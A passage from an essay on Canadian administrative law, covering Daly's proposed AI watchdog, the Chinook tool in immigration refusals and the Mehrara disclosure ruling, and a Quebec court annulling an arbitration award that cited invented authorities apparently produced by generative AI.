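He also worries about what happens after a claimant wins, because the same system may already have made many other unlawful decisions. Courts might have to give the authority time to repair a generally effective system instead of scrapping it. This would protect the public service, but people who had already received unlawful decisions could wait a long time for a correction.

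### A specialised watchdog

In the last part of his 2023 paper, Daly discusses his own response, a specialised watchdog that would help ensure that governments use technology lawfully and morally. By morality he means the demands of administrative justice. The limits he finds in judicial review suggest that the watchdog should be able to investigate without a complaint, so that it could examine approvals and enforcement targeting. They also suggest that it would need access to data about many cases and enough authority to make a department change a faulty tool.

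The watchdog would also need technical experts, and Daly had noted in 2020 that auditing software might create an expert caste that nobody could hold to account. Publishing the watchdog's methods and findings would reduce this risk, although few members of the public could check the technical work.

In a footnote to his lecture, Sales mentions a similar body, an "algorithm commission" to which courts could refer cases that raised possible systemic issues. It would supply the expertise that judges lack. But if it depended on referrals, it would see only the problems that someone had already brought to court. A watchdog that could start its own investigations would find others, though a refused applicant would benefit only if the department then had to reopen her case.

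## 2024–2026: disclosure of decision tools and the use of generative AI

While Daly was arguing for a watchdog in 2023, refused visa applicants were asking the Federal Court to examine immigration officers' use of Chinook, but they learned very little about it. Daly has since used one of their cases to work out when a court will order the government to disclose more.

### What Chinook does

The immigration department developed Chinook, a tool that runs on Microsoft Excel, in 2018 to keep up with a growing number of temporary visa applications. The official file stays in a separate case management system, which spreads an application over several screens. Chinook gathers the information into columns that an officer can scan. One module displays details such as the applicant's age and marital status, and another offers prewritten reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt.

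IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a departmental briefing to a parliamentary committee, reports that a 2020 sample study found Chinook made processing 18–30% more efficient. The department insists that Chinook neither uses AI to make decisions nor recommends them. Officers can add risk indicators, which warn colleagues about a trend or concern, and keywords that mark urgent applications, such as one from a wedding guest.

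Daly also doubts that Chinook counts as AI, but the Federal Court treated it as AI in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada, argued that the use of AI made an officer's refusal of his work permit unfair. The judge accepted that AI had assembled the officer's information but thought this irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court only had to ask whether it was fair and reasonable. *Aye-Aye to AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, called this the first reported Canadian ruling on AI assistance in administrative decisions, though the case involved no AI if the department is right about Chinook.

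### *Mehrara*: what the court would not order

*Haghshenas* did not settle which documents a court needs to see. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision Making*, the Federal Court had not decided in 2022 whether a record without Chinook's spreadsheets was deficient. The court took up the question in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024).

Fatemah Mehrara had studied chemical engineering and run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it. A Canadian university accepted her for a master's degree in management, and she applied for a study permit for herself and a visa for her son. An officer refused both. The officer doubted that Mehrara would leave Canada, because her son would be with her and the course did not seem to fit her career. The officer wrote in her notes that she had processed the file with the help of "Chinook 3+".

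Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion and that the record was incomplete without the material Chinook had generated. They filed an affidavit of more than 1,100 pages from William Tao, an immigration lawyer studying government automation as a graduate student. They did not file the usual motion for missing documents, because they saw no point in asking for Chinook material that the department deletes every day. Justice Battista decided the issue as if they had filed the motion.

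His test was whether the material was relevant to the error the applicants alleged. Their main complaint was that the officer's reasons did not match the evidence, which he could judge by reading the two together. He then went through the three things they wanted.

- **Working notes.** Officers jot these down while reading a file, and a user manual compares them to Post-it notes. The lawyers argued that they counted as reasons, like the notes in *Baker*. Battista disagreed, because officers write them before deciding and do not mean them to justify anything. He thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine every passing thought.
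- **Risk indicators.** Some of these originate in a tool that searches past applications for patterns linked to fraud and other bad outcomes, and then scans new applications for the same patterns. Battista found the concerns about this legitimate, since a badly chosen indicator could introduce bias. But Mehrara's file recorded no indicator, and the officer testified that she did not even know what the indicators were.
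- **The spreadsheet.** It organised the working notes, any risk indicators and information that was already in the main system. Battista found no evidence that it produced statistics or anything else of its own.

His reasoning on working notes is the least comfortable of the three, because an officer's prejudice is more likely to appear in private notes, as Lorenz's did in *Baker*, than in reasons she expects the applicant to read.

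Battista called the fettering claim speculative. The lawyers had pointed out that the officer did not produce her training manuals, that her affidavit resembled another officer's, and that by their calculation she had very little time for each file. He answered that the missing manuals did not show whether she could think independently, that a government lawyer might have suggested the wording, and that the calculation rested on untested assumptions. He also refused to drop the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence, which he said applicants should not find hard to rebut if the reasons ignore something important.

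Mehrara won on that basis. She had explained in detail why she needed management training to run a workshop. The officer did not explain why he or she remained unconvinced, or why bringing her son to Canada while leaving her spouse in Iran made Mehrara less likely to return. Battista found the refusal unreasonable and sent the applications to a different officer.

Daly ended by warning that the record, though complete in this case, might be incomplete in others, particularly where a file contained risk indicators. The department's daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", because the duty to justify public power would be hollow if nobody understood how officials had exercised it.

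### Daly's threshold for disclosure

In July 2025 Daly considered how much a person is entitled to know about the use of AI in her case. Based on *Mehrara*, he answered "not much at all". As he reads the judgment, an official owes the court no further details unless the reasons themselves indicate both that the official used AI or some simpler automation and that the way she used it could make the decision unreasonable or unfair. The note about Chinook 3+ met only the first condition. Daly knew of no Canadian case that had met both. He finds the rule consistent with deliberative secrecy, which has a similar exception.

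The judgment is slightly more favourable to applicants than Daly's summary suggests. Battista considered Tao's affidavit and the officer's cross-examination, as well as the officer's reasons, in deciding whether Chinook had anything to do with the alleged error. An applicant who complained about a risk indicator from the start and had outside evidence that it was discriminatory might therefore get the spreadsheet even if the reasons did not mention the indicator.

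Few applicants will have such evidence. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes a case in which speculation about the use of AI was not enough, and suggests that a 2025 ruling, *Pjetracaj*, may have begun a "clear evidence" standard. The immigration lawyer Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that applicants have to prove that a tool affected the outcome, although the information they need is often unavailable.

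Someone who asks before the official decides may do much better. Tao's master's thesis, *Fair Process* (2025), discusses *Ali*, another 2024 judgment by Battista. The minister wanted a tribunal to cancel a man's refugee status because his photograph resembled that of a Kenyan student. The man asked how officials had found and compared the pictures. The minister's side replied that officials had used a confidential manual technique and no facial recognition, and the tribunal accepted this. Battista held that the tribunal had acted unfairly, because the man was entitled to know the source and method of the evidence against him.

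*Ali* and *Mehrara* are consistent because they concern different duties. The man in *Ali* needed the information to answer an accusation, and under the *Baker* factors the threat to his refugee status called for a strict procedure. Mehrara wanted information for a court case about a study permit, and judges say officials owe permit applicants only a low level of fairness. Daly's threshold applies to what an official must later give a court, so it does not settle what a person can demand while her case is still open. Tao questions the gap in fairness between refugees and people applying for visas or permits, since someone who wants to claim refugee status inside Canada may first need a visitor's visa to get there.

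### Access requests and law reform

Daly concludes that judicial review is not the best way to find out how governments use technology, and that sceptics should focus on access-to-information requests and statutory reform. A judge orders disclosure only of what is relevant to an alleged error in one decision, whereas a journalist or lawyer can request a user manual without alleging any error. A statute could go further and require departments to keep and disclose certain records in every case.

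Access requests are much less useful for challenging a particular refusal. In its briefing, the department says it withholds keywords connected to investigative techniques and risk profiles because releasing them could encourage fraud. Tao reports that answers to requests are slow and heavily redacted. An applicant has only 15 days to go to court over an immigration decision made in Canada, or 60 days if officials made it abroad, so an answer may come too late. An access request also can't recover a spreadsheet that the department deleted on the day the officer used it.

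That makes legislation the more important half of Daly's advice. Tao recommends writing procedural protections into the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act so that officials get decisions right the first time. One modest protection would be a duty to keep the material a tool generates until the deadline for going to court has passed. A judge who thought the material relevant could then order the department to produce it, though the duty itself would not entitle anyone to see it.

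### Influence that leaves no trace in the reasons

Tao's main objection to reviewing decisions through their reasons is that some errors never appear in those reasons. The department might group applications by a shared characteristic and treat them all alike, yet each refusal would still seem to be about the individual applicant. He also cites a review of one of the department's triage models that raised the problem of overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. If such a model led an officer to refuse an application wrongly, the refusal would probably give the same kinds of grounds as any other.

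Tao gave expert evidence for the applicants in *Mehrara*, and Battista disregarded the parts of his affidavit that amounted to legal argument, so he is not a neutral commentator on the case. But Tao's objection doesn't depend on what Chinook did there. Suppose a triage model wrongly sends a nurse's visa application for close scrutiny, and the officer notices that her savings are modest and refuses it. The officer is right about the savings, so a court would probably uphold the refusal. Nobody would learn that other applicants with the same savings had gone through quickly because the model had sorted them differently.

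Some errors are visible on judicial review. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) surveys the Chinook cases up to *Mehrara*. In *Safarian*, a judge set aside a study permit refusal because its reasons were illogical. The refusal was largely boilerplate, apparently from Chinook. In *Khosravi*, the same judge faulted an officer for not responding to an applicant's study plan, and warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only a truncated view of the file.

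So the courts' approach works fairly well when a tool causes an officer to overlook evidence, because the officer's reasons will usually omit it, but works badly when a tool makes officers scrutinise some people more than others. Daly had recognised in 2023 that the record omits much of what matters about a tool, and his reading of *Mehrara* is better understood as describing the law than as defending it.

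### Daly's optimism about tribunals

Daly is more hopeful about AI in administrative tribunals, the specialised bodies that decide disputes over matters such as benefits, housing or refugee status. In *New Paper*, a December 2024 post on his blog, Administrative Law Matters, he announced a paper about them. He still had reservations about building AI into the daily work of government, but he thought tribunals might be an unusually good place to experiment because they have been meant to decide cases more efficiently and effectively since the nineteenth century.

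Daly listed five uses, from least to most audacious: communicating with the public and making websites easier to use, assigning cases to tribunal members, triaging files, drafting decisions and, conceivably, making them. He wanted careful analysis of the context before a tribunal adopted any of these uses.

By May 2026 Daly described himself as "increasingly bullish". In *You Couldn't Make it Up*, on Administrative Law Matters, he recalled suggesting that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text in response to instructions) could help tribunals write better reasons than humans could unaided. This is plausible, because the officer in *Mehrara* failed to respond to a detailed study plan, and software could easily have pointed that out before she sent the refusal.

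But reasons are also a court's main evidence of how an official thought. If a tribunal member decides on a hunch and software then writes a careful answer to every argument, the reasons will be better than the decision. Writing reasons also tests the decision, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. A tribunal would keep more of that benefit if its members wrote their own drafts and used software to look for gaps. Daly had warned that a lazy decision-maker might let generative AI make the decision.

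### An arbitrator's invented authorities

Daly thought this had apparently happened in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A centre that houses adults for Montreal's health services claimed about $1.2 million for a period when it had places available but received no payment. Its agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The notice came almost three years after the health authority's final refusal to pay, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

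The arbitrator's only authorities for his own analysis were a legal article that nobody could find, three court judgments whose citations led to unrelated cases, and an arbitration award that did not exist. The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not find that he had used AI. Justice Sheehan found, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He annulled the arbitrator's award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

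The arbitrator's conclusion may have been right. Sheehan noted a real Court of Appeal judgment that had upheld a similar notice requirement, and he rejected the claimants' argument that the award was contrary to public policy. He still did not uphold the award, because the parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to a decision from him. The health authority had relied on *Haghshenas*, but Sheehan distinguished the Chinook cases because the evidence in them showed that an officer had made the decision.

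Invented citations are strong evidence that the arbitrator did not check his sources. They are weaker evidence that software chose the outcome, since he could have decided first and then asked for supporting cases. That distinction matters much less under Sheehan's view of reasons. He held that arbitrators must write their own, although they may use researchers, clerks and translation help as long as they remain responsible for the text.

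The case involved a private arbitration, which limits how far it applies to government decisions. The court could not review the merits of the award, and annulled it because the arbitrator had departed from the procedure the parties had agreed on. Sheehan said that a minimal use of AI, or its use on a less important issue, might lead to a different result. He also left open whether a court conducting judicial review could uphold a reasonable decision despite a similar breach. Daly calls the case a cautionary tale for anyone who adjudicates.

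### Prompts, watermarks and a case for abstaining

Daly also argues from the ruling that if reasons contain invented sources or other signs of generative AI, a court may be justified in lifting deliberative secrecy and requiring the decision-maker to explain how he used the software, including the prompts he typed. Prompts could show whether the arbitrator had already decided when he used the software, which fake citations cannot show. "Explain why this notice was too late" suggests that he had, while "Who should win?" suggests that he had not. This is Daly's own inference, as Sheehan did not mention prompts. The method would also work only if someone had kept the prompts.

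A tribunal member could cite a case that doesn't exist without using AI, by copying the citation from a party's submissions. Daly notes that adjudicators are allowed to incorporate the parties' submissions into their reasons, and those submissions may contain AI errors. Karas describes *Hussein*, a 2025 immigration case in which a lawyer submitted authorities that a legal research tool had invented.

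Daly suggests that tribunals could ban generative AI and enforce the ban by making members write on computers that can't access it. They could instead provide an internal system that watermarks the text it generates. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, prefers that tribunals not use it. She wrote a textbook on Canadian administrative law and advises bodies that exercise statutory powers. She draws five risks from the judgment: invented sources, rigid logic unsuited to discretion, hidden biases, the loss of deliberative secrecy when a system reuses what people enter, and the loss of public trust.

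Blake reads the ruling as forbidding decision-makers to delegate the writing of reasons to anyone, though she acknowledges that the court left room for insignificant uses of AI. Her title goes further than Sheehan did as a statement of law, because he accepted that using AI as a drafting tool would not always invalidate a decision. It is still sensible advice for a cautious tribunal, since a member who uses AI to save time on a draft may have the whole decision set aside. The Federal Court has also been cautious, promising in its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public.

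Blake also stresses that a court needs proof that the decision-maker used AI. In this case, the decision-maker's invented sources provided it. Software that cited real cases accurately would leave no such proof. The losing party would have the same difficulty as a visa applicant whose file a triage model had sorted wrongly, because nothing in the reasons would give a court grounds to ask questions. Daly's watermark could solve this for a tribunal's own software, but only if the parties could see it.
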